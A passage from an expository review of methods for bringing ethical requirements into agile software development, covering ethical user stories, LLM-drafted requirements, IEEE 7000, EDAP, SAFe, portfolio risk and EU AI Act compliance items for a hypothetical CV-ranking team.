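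Even if the gap in human-centred stories is real, it is a weak measure of ethics. A story about making a menu easier to read is human-centred. The harbour story about finding a face could count as human-centred too, since the researchers filed it under that heading. In 2021 the group thought of ethical user stories as high-quality human-centred stories, but it dropped the human focus from the definition after the harbour project. The experiment supports only the claim that teams given ECCOLA cards and a lecture on ethical frameworks wrote more about users. It does not show that they paid more attention to the risks on the cards.

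### From 367 notes to 254 stories

Halme and colleagues combined these 298 stories with two further sets, for a total of 689.

| Who wrote the stories | For what system | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| 15 student teams | software for a real company | 298 |
| 27 students from the same course, working alone | a hypothetical system | 137 |
| 8 researchers, from workshop notes | the smart harbour | 254 |

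The researchers used the 137 individual stories to work out what makes a story ethical. Three evaluators compared each story with the ECCOLA cards, two more did the same, and all five discussed the unclear cases. They counted 54 stories, or 39%, as ethical. A story about a harm that no ECCOLA card covers would not count as ethical under this test. Some of the students had used ECCOLA and others had not, but the researchers do not break the 54 down by group, so the figure doesn't show whether the cards affected how many ethical stories the students wrote.

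Twenty-one of the students timed themselves on 102 stories. A story took 18 minutes on average, ranging from 6 to 37. Some students were slower than others, but ethical stories took no longer than ordinary ones. These times are encouraging for a team worried about the extra work, although they exclude the discussion beforehand. The harbour workshops had 51 participants and lasted one and a half to two hours each. If everyone attended one workshop, the workshops took 18 to 24 person-minutes per story before writing began.

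In each workshop, the people responsible for one part of the project chose the ECCOLA cards. Participants then split into small groups, each with a researcher to help, and wrote notes on a shared online whiteboard. For passenger flow, they spent about ten minutes on each of five cards: traceability, privacy and data, system security, system safety, and auditability. The people responsible for passenger flow did not choose the cards on stakeholder analysis, fairness or human oversight, though the plans included video surveillance.

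The three workshops produced 367 notes. Eight researchers reviewed them in online meetings and wrote 254 stories. For passenger flow, 193 notes led to 125 stories. The researchers could not use about a third of those notes because they were too vague or were a single word.

The writers were seven doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, and half of them had no work experience in software development. In interviews afterwards, they called the method effective and said that a set procedure reduced the pressure because they could think of the task as writing plain user stories. But they found it difficult to write for an unfamiliar setting. Some felt that the process was unfinished because nobody had mentioned validation, and one thought that the industrial or institutional partners should do it. Halme, Agbese and colleagues (2022) accept the point and leave validation to the partners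 at a later stage.

This matters for stories like the one about compulsory consent. Researchers who did not run the harbour wrote the stories, rather than the workshop participants who knew it. Halme, Agbese and colleagues conclude that the method needs a separate validation phase whenever the people who know the setting do not write the stories.

Halme and colleagues also do not track whether the harbour stories were built into the product. Teaching staff checked whether teams in the student project had built what their stories required, but no one did so elsewhere. There, the researchers rely on the general assumption that well-written stories are more likely to get built. Their finding that teams can implement ethics through user stories is therefore sound for a six-week course but untested for the harbour. Marianna Jantunen, one of the researchers, proposed the method again in a 2025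 doctoral thesis. In the University of Jyväskylä's *Dissertation* (2025), a news item about the thesis, Jantunen hopes that such measures will "at best" lead to more ethical applications.

### Does ethics fit into a backlog item?

Some agile practitioners would object to writing ethical requirements as user stories, because a team removes a backlog item when the work is finished, but privacy or fairness applies to everything the team builds. Scaled Agile Framework's *Nonfunctional Requirements*, guidance for companies with many agile teams, states that non-functional requirements "are not backlog items" and treats them as lasting constraints that belong in acceptance criteria and the Definition of Done. For example, if a company has chosen one sign-in protocol, every new item that involves signing in must include that protocol in its acceptance criteria.

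By this reasoning, the recruitment team would be wrong to write a single story called "make the ranking fair". The team might compare the groups, adjust the model, close the story and move on. When it retrained the model on new data two months later, the difference between groups could return, with no open item to remind the developers of it.

Mike Cohn, whose book on user stories the Jyväskylä researchers follow, thinks constraints can also be written as user stories. In Mountain Goat Software's *Non-functional Requirements as User Stories*, Cohn recalls a chief technology officer who stopped a team from creating a second database for orders. If the team had written down only the rule, it might have forgotten the reason within months, asked a product owner who had no objection, and built the second database. A story records who wanted the constraint and why. The recruitment team's rule against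 using postcodes could look arbitrary to a developer who joins next year, and a story in the name of an applicant from a poor district would explain it. Cohn adds that a team should drop the template when it makes the wording confusing.

Cohn also addresses the problem of closing a story too early. Mountain Goat Software's *Estimating Non-Functional Requirements* separates the effort of first meeting a requirement from the effort of continuing to meet it, which Cohn compares to a tax. In Cohn's example, a team completes 30 points of work per sprint, points being a common agile unit for estimates. Performance testing takes six points every fourth sprint, which averages 1.5 points per sprint, a tax of 5%. The recruitment team could write one story for building the comparison between groups, then reserve time to repeat it whenever the model changes. The recurring check could go into the Definition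 of Done. Scrum allows any of these arrangements because, as *How To Handle Non Functional Requirements (NFRs)* (2019) points out, it prescribes no particular way to handle such requirements.

Many ethical requirements are ordinary features that a team can build and finish, such as a notice on an application form or a button for requesting a second look. Kemell, Vakkuri and Halme (2022), in *Utilizing User Stories to Bring AI Ethics into Practice in Software Engineering*, note that ethical user stories can express functional requirements as well as non-functional ones.

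A more serious difficulty is that teams can rank an ethical story below everything customers pay for, which they cannot do with a condition in the Definition of Done. The ethical reference makes these stories easy to find and therefore easy to postpone as a group. Halme and colleagues say they still want to study how companies prioritise these stories and whether the companies build them.

### Requirements drafted by language models

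In the simplest form of automated drafting, a developer gives a language model a description of the system and a list of values, and asks for user stories with acceptance criteria. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed) tries a more elaborate method, MALEA, which uses four agents that are instances of the same language model with different instructions.

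1. The requirements engineer reads the system description and drafts at least five stories on transparency, fairness and data.
2. The quality inspector looks for stories that are vague, too long, hard to estimate or about several things at once. The engineer revises the draft.
3. The ethics advocate looks for ethical problems affecting each stakeholder and rejects general phrases such as "all ages" in favour of a list of the groups meant. The engineer revises again.
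4. The documentation assistant prints the final version.

A limit of two rounds of criticism prevents the agents from arguing endlessly over minor faults.

The researchers tested MALEA on two real applications, one that translates Saudi Sign Language from video into text and one that detects fake reviews in Arabic. They interviewed one researcher who had helped develop each application, using ECCOLA's topics on transparency, fairness and data. The interviews lasted about half an hour and produced 13 requirements for the sign language app and eight for the review system. The researchers then counted how many of these requirements MALEA recovered, and how many its underlying model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, recovered from a single prompt.

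| | Single prompt | MALEA |
|---|---|---|
| Sign language: requirements recovered | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 7 of 13 (53.8%) |
| Fake reviews: requirements recovered | 6 of 8 (75%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) |
| Both together | 14 of 21 (66.7%) | 14 of 21 (66.7%) |
| Relevant extras that only this method produced | 5 | 16 |

Each method recovered one more requirement than the other in one of the two cases, so they tied overall. The paper's conclusion nevertheless states that MALEA recovered 81% across both systems, against 75% for the single prompt. These percentages appear to count duplicates. For fake reviews, MALEA produced 18 statements that matched something from the interview, but they covered only seven of the eight requirements. Across both cases, MALEA produced 30 matching statements and missed seven requirements, and 30 out of 37 is 81%. The same calculation for the single prompt gives 21 out of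 28, or 75%.

MALEA did better at proposing relevant requirements that the interviews had missed, such as a plan for responding to incidents. It also made vague requirements more precise. The single prompt produced a requirement for encrypted video, while MALEA specified encryption standards. MALEA also gave the operators 72 hours to answer an appeal from someone whose review the system had wrongly flagged. A deadline like this is easy to test, but the model made it up, and a busy team could adopt it without asking the people who handle appeals. Elsewhere MALEA left a placeholder, for example for the largest acceptable difference between groups. A placeholder is probably more useful for a value judgement, because somebody has to fill it in.

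Neither method proposed that people who appear in the sign language training videos should sign a consent form, though consent is a familiar topic. Both also missed a rule to ignore expressions whose meaning varies between Arabic dialects, a problem the review system's developer knew about. Results also varied between runs. The single prompt once produced a suggestion that the training videos should include women wearing hijabs and niqabs, but the suggestion did not appear consistently when the researchers repeated the prompt. The scores in the table come from one run per case.

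Even a high score would show only that the model agreed with one developer after a short conversation. The researchers asked no deaf people what they needed from the app. They also left out ECCOLA's themes of accountability and human oversight, so the test provides little information about who is responsible for a mistranslation or when a human interpreter should take over.

Two studies point to further weaknesses, though neither used the strongest models now available. *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral 7B on turning app reviews into user stories. The models often produced overlapping stories from similar reviews, which suggests that a team would have to remove many near-duplicates. The study was not specifically about ethics. *Ethics Testing* (2026) includes a case study in which ChatGPT writes requirements. Rephrasing the role in a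 prompt, for example from "teacher" to someone who would like to teach, may change whether the model behaves ethically, so a team that drafts stories this way should try several wordings.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old, and a current model would probably recover more of the interview requirements, but changing the model would not by itself change what the team asks for. MALEA's opening instruction is to produce requirements for building the system described. If the recruitment team pasted in its plan for a CV ranking, the model might well suggest a notice, an appeal or a human check, but nothing in the instruction would lead it to suggest a simple filter instead. The team could add that option to the prompt in one sentence, though a manager would still have to be willing to consider the answer.

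## Methods that start from human values, from the team to the portfolio

A team that writes ethical user stories usually knows what product it will build and looks for ethical conditions the product should meet. Value-based methods start earlier, with what matters to the people the system will affect, and derive the product's requirements from that. Older methods of this kind assume a long planning phase before anyone writes code, which agile teams try to avoid. Some researchers have therefore tried to fit these methods into sprints, and others have studied how values could influence decisions by managers above the team.

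### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value sensitive design from the 1990s onwards, in research on how people interact with computers. The method combines three kinds of investigation.

- In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system will affect, which values it could support or harm, and what those values mean in this setting. They include indirect stakeholders, who never use the system but feel its effects.
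- In an empirical investigation, they interview, survey or observe these people to find out what they care about and how they behave.
- In a technical investigation, they examine how particular features of a technology help or hinder those values.

Designers move back and forth between the three. The recruitment team would identify applicants as indirect stakeholders and consider what fairness means for them. In interviews, applicants might say they mind most that nobody read their CV. The team might then look at the recruiter's screen and notice that a ranked list of 400 names encourages recruiters to stop after the first page. It would then have to revisit its definition of fairness, which covered how the software scores a CV but not whether anyone reads it.

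Value sensitive design has produced more than 200 case studies but no process strict enough for companies to follow consistently, according to *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022). Spiekermann and Winkler promote a rival method, but researchers without that interest give a similar account. *How Can Human Values Be Addressed in Agile Methods?* (Hussain, Shahin and colleagues, 2021) reports only isolated attempts to use value sensitive design across software development and says it is not yet established in daily practice.

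### IEEE 7000, from context to requirement

The rival method is value-based engineering, which IEEE standardized as IEEE 7000 in 2021. It covers all kinds of systems, with or without AI. Spiekermann and Winkler both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, and Spiekermann was its vice-chair. They describe a project as having six steps.

1. Context: the organisation describes how it expects the system to operate, studies the place where people will use it, and brings in a wide group of stakeholders.
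2. Values: the project team and stakeholder representatives answer three questions, each based on a moral theory. Which values would the system promote or harm if people used it on a large scale (utilitarianism)? How would it affect people's character in the long run (virtue ethics)? Which principles that it touches do the participants want society to keep (duty ethics)? Where the local culture has an ethical tradition of its own, they add a fourth question.
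3. Clusters: the team groups the answers under core values, such as privacy. Below each core value it lists "value qualities", the specific ways in which the system could respect or undermine it. Stakeholders usually overlook some of these, so the team adds others from law and philosophy.
4. Ranking: executives and stakeholder representatives put the clusters in order. Their seven criteria include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and whether leaders can personally accept responsibility for the priorities.
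5. Requirements: the team turns each value quality into an "ethical value requirement", preferably with a threshold that somebody can test.
6. Risk-based design: for each requirement, the team asks what could prevent the system from meeting it, and designs a control against each threat. If the stakes are especially high, it also estimates the likelihood and damage and records the risk that remains.

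A specialist called a value lead guides the project through these steps but is not "the person in charge of ethics". The team numbers every item and records it in a value register, so anyone can trace a technical feature back to the value behind it.

The following table traces privacy through the whole process for the recruitment software. The value quality and the first sentence of the requirement follow an example by Spiekermann and Winkler, and the rest is invented.

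| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Applicants upload CVs to an employer's website, and software ranks them for a recruiter. |
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | Applicants can give consent easily, with information that they can find at once and understand without special knowledge. In a test, nine out of ten can say what the software does with their CV. |
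| Organisational measure | Management agrees to tell applicants openly about the ranking. |
| Threat | Applicants consent only because they fear that refusing will end their application. |
| Control | The software puts the CVs of people who refuse at random places in the recruiter's list and does not mark them. |

The control is ordinary work that fits into a sprint. The search for threats is the most useful part of this example. In the smart harbour project, a user story made consent a condition of buying a ticket. A team that had asked what could make consent meaningless might have noticed the problem. The organisational measure matters too, because developers can't write an honest notice if management wants to keep the ranking secret.

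Value leads are supposed to stop participants from starting with a ready-made list of principles. Spiekermann and Winkler support this rule with an exercise at their university in Vienna, in which students analysed a system that tracked the location of older customers in a fashion shop. Students who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Others, who had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers, concluded that helpfulness was the most important value. Customers minded the tracking less if it brought a sales assistant quickly. The two groups also differed in whom they had met, so the exercise doesn't show that the list caused the difference, and it is better evidence for talking to the people concerned than for avoiding lists.

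The exercise also shows why the ranking criteria are needed. If the shop followed only its customers' priorities, it might neglect privacy. The criteria require it to consider existing ethical guidelines, and Spiekermann and Winkler expect that comparing the list with laws and international agreements would move privacy back up.

### Ethical Software Engineering

An agile team can't easily finish all six steps before its first sprint. *Bringing Ethical Values into Agile Software Engineering*, a 2024 conference paper by Zimmermann, Stocker and Kapferer, spreads parts of IEEE 7000 over the meetings and documents that agile teams already have. Their method, Ethical Software Engineering, has nine practices. Four are standard agile practices, such as sprint planning, that they leave unchanged. They extend three others: the retrospective, the Definition of Done, and the "definition of ready", a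 list of conditions a backlog item must meet before the team starts on it. The remaining two, story valuation and the ethical review, are new.

In story valuation, the team adds two clauses to the usual user story. The recruiter's story about ranking CVs might end with "and that efficiency and consistency are promoted, accepting that applicants' privacy and control over their application are reduced." The last clause is useful because it makes the team write down what somebody will lose. But here the recruiter accepts a loss that falls on applicants, so a careful team would check who bears each loss and whether anyone has asked them.

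Teams can find the values by questioning the product vision, by asking whom each user story helps or harms, or by picking two or three values from the IEEE 7000 catalogue and explaining why they matter for the product. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting while the team is still forming the product vision and returning to the exercise in later sprints as needed.

The team holds the ethical review at the end of a sprint or project. It checks whether the software passed the tests for its ethical requirements, whether any new feature conflicts with those requirements or with a member's beliefs, and whether the team has followed the relevant codes of conduct. It records the answers in a report. The team also asks whether all members would use the new features themselves and let their closest relatives use them, if these people belong to the target audience. The target audience for the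 CV ranking is recruiters, so the team would learn more by asking whether its members would want the software to rank a relative's CV.

Some of the original process is lost in the move to sprints. Zimmermann and colleagues matched the standard's processes with agile practices and found no direct counterpart for exploring the context, and none at all for risk-based design, which they expect to emerge as the work goes on. They also made several elements of the standard optional to make the method appeal to agile teams. A team can therefore follow Ethical Software Engineering without visiting the place where people will use its product or searching for threats like the one in the table.

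The tests so far are small. Two of the three researchers applied an early version to two of their own projects. After a thorough revision, all three spent half a day applying it to a fictitious same-day delivery service for an online shop. They found the method readable and useful, but had trouble with time management, larger projects and conflicts between stakeholders. They also built a prototype program that searches code and project documents for signs that a value might be at risk. It worked technically but raised ethical concerns of its own, and they put it aside for further research.

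### Ethical deliberation for agile processes

A group in Munich that includes Niina Zuber, Jan Gogoll and the software engineer Alexander Pretschner designed its method, ethical deliberation in agile processes (EDAP), around sprints from the beginning. The Bavarian digital transformation institute bidt ran the project. According to its *Ethical deliberation for agile software processes EDAP scheme*, the method is meant to let a team structure the ethical side of its decisions and argue for them clearly enough for others to scrutinise.

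Gogoll and colleagues divide the deliberation into three steps. In the descriptive step, the team collects the values that its company, its industry, society and its own members attach to the product. In the normative step, it tests planned features against those values. The team asks whether it would want a feature in all similar situations, whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks when the outcome is uncertain, and which attitudes the feature encourages in people. In the applied step, the team turns its conclusions into technical or organisational solutions.

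The question about all similar situations can help the recruitment team find a harm that no fairness metric for a single model would detect. If one employer uses the software, an applicant who scores badly may suffer little harm, because other employers will read the same CV. If every employer used it, that applicant might never reach a recruiter.

The product owner and the client agree on the central values in a "sprint 0", before regular work begins, and put them in the backlog. The team then weighs these values mostly during sprint planning. Many backlog items need no ethical discussion. When an item does, the discussion has a time limit and must end in a decision. If the team can't agree in time, it leaves the feature out of that sprint and returns it to the product owner with a note of the disputed points. The product owner can bring in an ethics specialist while the team works on something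 else.

EDAP's designers object that IEEE 7000 treats ethical issues as identifiable before a team writes any software. Their worked example is a talking doll that runs on ChatGPT. When the team designs the doll's internet connection, one developer realises that the traffic shows when a child is playing and therefore when someone is at home. A colleague suggests sending meaningless data at random times to hide the pattern. A workshop on children's values would probably have listed privacy but been less likely to identify this leak. The comparison is a little unfair to IEEE 7000, whose later steps include a search for technical threats.

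| | Ethical Software Engineering | EDAP |
|---|---|---|
| Who deliberates | the development team, with or without a separate value lead | the product owner and client first, then the team |
| Before the first sprint | valuation of the product vision | agreement on central values in sprint 0 |
| During planning | two extra clauses in user stories | a time-limited discussion of difficult items |
| At the end of a sprint | ethical review | a check of sensitive features, and changes to the agreed values if needed |
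| What the team writes down | valued stories, a value register, a review report | values in the backlog, disputed points, reasons for decisions |

In both methods, developers do most of the ethical work themselves. Other researchers have proposed putting an ethicist in every team, but Gogoll and colleagues think software companies could not justify the cost and that too few ethicists understand software. They add that delegation often fails anyway. When people asked Google to remove links about them from its search results, in at least some cases an engineer marked the request as a bug and so in effect made the final decision, without a last check by the legal department.

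### Time, cost and evidence from real teams

Value-based engineering is expensive, as its proponents admit. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that a company applying it to an existing product must be prepared to invest heavily, because the analysis often leads to a different architecture. Suppliers of connected services must open their systems to inspection, and the company may have to drop suppliers that refuse. In an interview after one project, the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system.

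The same officer would "definitely use it again", and Spiekermann and Winkler argue that the effort pays off. In three case studies, stakeholders named an average of 16 to 19 values each. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways in which the platform could violate values and 63 in which it could promote them. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method reveals ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development and generates more product ideas. These numbers show that structured questions make people think of more things, but not that the finished products harmed fewer people. A team with 54 possible violations also still has to decide which ones to work on. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) list measuring how ethical a system is as an open challenge.

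Lighter methods take less effort but leave more for the team to work out. EDAP offers questions and a time limit, and two developers can answer the same questions differently. Gogoll and colleagues reply that this is unavoidable, because no list of rules can settle a conflict between values in advance, and that ethical deliberation is a skill people must practise. That is a good reason not to expect answers from a checklist, but relying on skill makes the method depend on training and a supportive employer. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) praises EDAP but argues that it assumes greater abilities than most organisations have, since many fail to meet even their own primary goals.

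Gogoll largely accepts the point about employers. In an interview with bidt, he says that teams need time, resources and incentives to raise ethical questions, and that doing so is hard when a company cares only about efficiency and speed to market. He also thinks AI coding assistants make developers' judgement more important, because the assistants produce code quickly without understanding the social setting where people will use it.

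Even a team with enough time may lack the concepts it needs. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) says that agile meetings give people a place to negotiate how they understand an ethical problem, but that a lack of shared understanding "is not a scheduling problem". Working in small steps can make that lack of understanding worse over time. The paper cites earlier critics who argue that agile development discourages teams from examining a product's basic assumptions and its effects on society.

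Trials that could settle these disagreements are hard to find. The EDAP project, which ended in December 2025, produced a framework, several papers and a textbook. bidt's *Ethics in agile software development (EDAP)* lists these but no trial with working teams. The textbook, Gogoll and Zuber's *Introduction to Ethical Software Development* (2026), ends with a chapter on how organisations can make deliberation possible.

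Two other recent papers do not fill the gap. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) uses value-based engineering to identify which values a career-counselling chatbot supports or undermines. It analyses conversations with the chatbot, so it shows that the vocabulary works for examining a language model, but not how the process works in sprints. *From Ethical Values to Process Quality in Agile Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a framework for managers that links ethical values to observable quality indicators. For now, the best evidence from real organisations comes from case studies that the designers of value-based engineering ran or reported.

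### Human values in a company with 25 agile teams

Another problem in large companies is that a value one team adopts may never reach other teams. Many large companies use the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe), which coordinates groups of agile teams through joint planning meetings. Hussain and colleagues, most of them at Monash University in Australia, spent a year with the roughly 500-person IT unit of a large public organisation that had used SAFe for three years. They interviewed 16 people for 30 to 45 minutes each and observed four two-day planning meetings for about 45 hours in all. Each meeting brought together 25 teams of about ten people.

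They used a psychological model of ten basic human values, which include power and achievement as well as benevolence and security. A company could therefore build "human values" into its software without making it more ethical. The model helps people discuss what users want, but somebody still has to decide which of those wants deserve support.

In the planning meetings, participants talked mainly about functions, deadlines and dependencies between teams. They sometimes mentioned matters related to values, such as accessibility, but did not discuss values explicitly. One interviewee, who coordinated the teams, called SAFe "a little soulless". The version in use at the time defined value as economic worth to the business and the customer.

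The interviewees suggested where values could enter the process.

| Place | Changes to what exists | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | state the value in the "so that" part of a user story, and in larger backlog items | checklists, legal requirements, company directives |
| Roles | product owners keep values in view | champions, mentors, translators, promoters and officers for values |
| Meetings | include values in the goals of joint planning | separate conversations about values |
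| Testing | ask users whether the software met their expectations about values | none |
| Culture | none | hiring people who share the organisation's values, leaders who set an example, shared responsibility for values |

Eleven interviewees favoured changing user stories. One example was a story about sharing a system with trusted advisers "so that I feel empowered". They disagreed about daily meetings. One person wanted to use them to ask how the day's work upheld a value, but a developer thought people would ignore the question. Several wanted someone who could explain values in terms developers understand, but the developer who described the role called such people "unicorns".

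Hussain and colleagues conclude that companies can adapt SAFe with modest changes, but the interviews show only that experienced staff can imagine such changes. Nobody had tried them, and the researchers point out that the organisation had not made the simple change to user stories. They chose the organisation because it had a handbook of values and wanted to include them in its work, so its staff were probably more receptive than most. Only one of the 16 interviewees was listed as a developer, although developers would have to carry out many of the changes.

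The organisation used the simplest version of SAFe, which coordinates teams and programmes. Larger versions add a portfolio level, where a company manages all its products together. The study did not cover that level.

### Where companies fund and drop products

A team can see its own backlog but not the other projects the company could fund. Suppose the recruitment company can afford one more team and has three proposals: CV ranking, a tool for scheduling interviews, and better access for blind applicants. Choosing between them means comparing their costs, likely sales and fit with the company's strategy. This is part of portfolio management, which also covers decisions about which products to continue or end and which partnerships to enter. Portfolio managers control the budget and can move staff from a cancelled product to another. They have usually chosen a proposal before the product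 owner writes a user story about ranking.

Agbese, Khan, Mohanani and Abrahamsson (2023), in *Implementing AI Ethics*, interviewed ten executives, managers and consultants from ten Finnish software companies about how they deal with ethical requirements. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes each, and the researchers compared the answers with the EU expert group's guidelines for trustworthy AI.

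The interviewees variously understood ethical requirements as general business ethics, technical qualities such as reliability, a source of business risk, or compliance with the GDPR, but they implemented them as legal duties. The requirements had no financial value for the interviewees because customers did not ask for them. One said that if customers do not demand strong ethical consideration, they are not ready to pay for it, "and then I am not ready to build it". Another said ethics did not appear in the company's financial plans or product road map, and thought perhaps it should.

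The sample was small, and the researchers found most of it through personal contacts. They had tested their questions on one of the interviewees, a member of their own research group. The paper gives no count of how many people held each view, and it attributes nearly the same statement about the GDPR to two different interviewees. It does show how some managers reason, which is consistent with earlier research cited by Agbese and colleagues, in which product teams rarely raised ethical requirements with executives unless a law was involved.

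The interviewees already paid attention to risk, so Agbese and colleagues propose describing ethical requirements as risks and passing them down through the company's existing agile planning.

| Level | Agile unit | Document about ethical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | theme, a strategic area for investment | a vision that names the main risks |
| Middle management | epic, a large body of work within a theme | a risk management plan |
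| Operations | feature, a part of the product that customers can use | a risk assessment report |
| Development team | user story | a list or register of risks |

Information also travels upwards, from a team's register to the assessment report and then to the management plan. At the recruitment company, a developer's note about automatic rejection could reach the managers who promised the feature. This is an advantage over card decks, whose notes may never leave the team. But Agbese and colleagues have not tested the scheme, and they acknowledge that it does not explain how managers should identify ethical requirements.

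Treating ethics as risk also has a drawback, because a risk to the company is not the same as harm to other people. An applicant whom the software wrongly ranks last will probably never find out or complain, so the error costs the vendor nothing. A portfolio manager who looks only at business risk would worry more about a small flaw that could reach the newspapers. Agbese and colleagues similarly warn that the importance of ethical requirements should go beyond financial value.

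### Can the outcome be "do not build this"?

A method for project-level decisions should allow people to refuse a project as well as improve the product. The methods differ considerably in how far they allow this.

| Method | Where a refusal could arise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Value sensitive design | any investigation may reveal a conflict that no design can resolve | a set point at which someone must decide |
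| IEEE 7000 | after the ranking of values, when the company decides whether to invest | a rule for which findings should stop the project |
| Ethical Software Engineering | when the team asks why the system would be a good idea without any business reasons | support for "go" or "no-go" decisions, which its designers leave to future work |
| EDAP | when the team tests a feature or fails to agree on it in time | authority over the product as a whole |
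| Proposals for SAFe | at a kick-off meeting, if participants question the project itself | a portfolio level, and any step for rejecting a project |
| Ethical risk in the portfolio | when products compete for money | a way to identify ethical problems, and a limit on acceptable risk |

IEEE 7000 comes closest. Before the company writes any ethical requirements, its leaders have to consider whether stakeholders think the system is good for society. If most applicants told the recruitment company that they did not want software to rank them, its leaders would find it hard to honestly answer yes. In Spiekermann and Winkler's account, however, the criteria are for ranking values, and the decision to invest comes next. They do not say who should make that decision or whether stakeholders can block it. Later steps proceed as if the company will build the system.

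Timing matters as much as the procedure. In the telemedicine project, the managers had already fixed the purpose of the business, so they were less willing to change it in response to the ethical analysis. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore advise starting the analysis as early as possible in product design. The recruitment company has the same problem, because its managers have promised the ranking to customers.

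EDAP lets developers keep a disputed feature out of the next sprint, but the product owner can bring it back two weeks later, perhaps with a new argument or more pressure. This limited power to refuse may be enough to stop a single feature, such as automatic rejection, but is unlikely to stop a product that executives have funded.

A company could combine the parts that work. It could carry out only the first four steps of IEEE 7000 for each proposal before managers meet to choose between CV ranking, interview scheduling and better access. That would take a few workshops with recruiters and applicants, and the managers would have the results while all three proposals were still open. They would also need to agree beforehand on what would count against a proposal, because otherwise they would probably decide based on expected sales.

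## Legal and ethical rules in the Definition of Done and other team documents

Scrum doesn't allow a team to release or present work that fails the Definition of Done. This makes a condition there harder to avoid than an ethical user story, which a product owner can leave at the bottom of the backlog for months, or a discussion of values, which managers can skip when they fund a product. Some researchers and companies have therefore started to write legal and ethical rules into documents that teams already use.

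Somebody first picks a duty from a law or the company's principles that a team can fulfil in its daily work. They reword it as a condition that a colleague can check, such as "a test confirms that the software deletes applications after six months". The team then adds conditions for finished software to the Definition of Done, and rules about who does what to the working agreement, a short text on how team members cooperate. If a developer later forgets to include this deletion, the work fails the check and returns to the backlog.

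A company can also impose such conditions on all its teams at once. Under the Scrum Guide, every team must meet its organisation's standard Definition of Done and may add conditions to it.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

Much of the recent work starts from the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems by how risky their use is. It bans a few practices and sets detailed duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as a high-risk use, so these duties will cover the recruitment company's ranking. The company is the provider because it develops the system and markets it under its own name. Each employer that uses the ranking is a deployer.

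A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life (Article 9), control the quality of the data (Article 10), and write technical documentation (Article 11) and instructions for deployers (Article 13). The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14).

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The dates below come mainly from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

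| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | the bans that the Omnibus added |
| 2 December 2027 | duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | duties for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers |

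The delay was partly due to late technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the corresponding duty, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management. The recruitment team has about 26 sprints left before its duties begin, and most of those duties don't yet have an official standard it can look up.

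### From 113 articles to twelve items

The Act specifies results and leaves companies to decide how to achieve them. It doesn't specify whether a team should keep its list of risks in the backlog, or whether the product owner is responsible for human oversight. Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with a guideline for teams in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*. They published it in August 2026 but still gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the duties for high-risk systems, so teams that use it will need to substitute the new dates.

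The researchers worked in four phases.

1. They assessed all 113 articles on three dimensions: technical (data, monitoring and software), normative (duties of providers and deployers) and organisational (roles and processes).
2. They gave each article a high, medium or low rating on each dimension. "High" meant that a team has to deal with the article in its own work. The highest of the three ratings became the overall rating, so an article could qualify on one dimension alone. If an article's rating was still uncertain after a second look, they rated it medium.
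3. They linked every highly rated article to problems that earlier studies had found in agile teams working with AI, such as unclear ownership or compliance documents that pile up outside the team's normal files.
4. They grouped the results into five clusters and wrote items small enough for a team to handle in an existing meeting or document.

Most of the highly rated articles set out duties for high-risk systems. Fewer articles rated highly on the technical dimension than on the other two, because the Act mostly regulates technology indirectly, through documents and processes.

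The table paraphrases the twelve items. The last column gives the median ratings by 11 practitioners, on a scale from 1 to 5, for how understandable, relevant and feasible each item was.

| Cluster | Item | Articles | Where it goes | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Assign responsibility for AI explicitly | 3, 16, 26 | working agreement | 4, 4, 4 |
| Roles | Record these roles in team documents | 3, 16, 26 | working agreement, Definition of Done | 4, 4, 4 |
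| Risk and quality | Check and document data quality continuously | 10 | Definition of Done, backlog refinement | 4, 4, 4 |
| Risk and quality | Identify, assess and document AI risks repeatedly | 9 | backlog refinement, retrospective | 5, 4, 4 |
| Risk and quality | Have people review AI outputs regularly | 14 | sprint review | 5, 5, 5 |
| Transparency | Document work so that AI's influence is traceable | 11, 13 | Definition of Done, decision log | 4, 4, 3 |
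| Transparency | Be open about AI's influence in regular meetings | 50 | sprint review | 5, 4, 4 |
| Monitoring | Discuss changes in regulation | 17, 72 | retrospective | 4, 3, 3 |
| Monitoring | Set up a procedure for checking compliance | 17, 72 | Definition of Done, retrospective | 5, 4, 4 |
| Sandboxes | Deploy AI in a sandbox before real use | 57 | sandbox protocol | 4, 4, 4 |
| Sandboxes | Discuss the sandbox results | 57 | sprint review, retrospective, sandbox protocol | 4, 4, 4 |
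| Sandboxes | Document the use of the sandbox | 57 | decision log, sandbox protocol | 4, 3, 4 |

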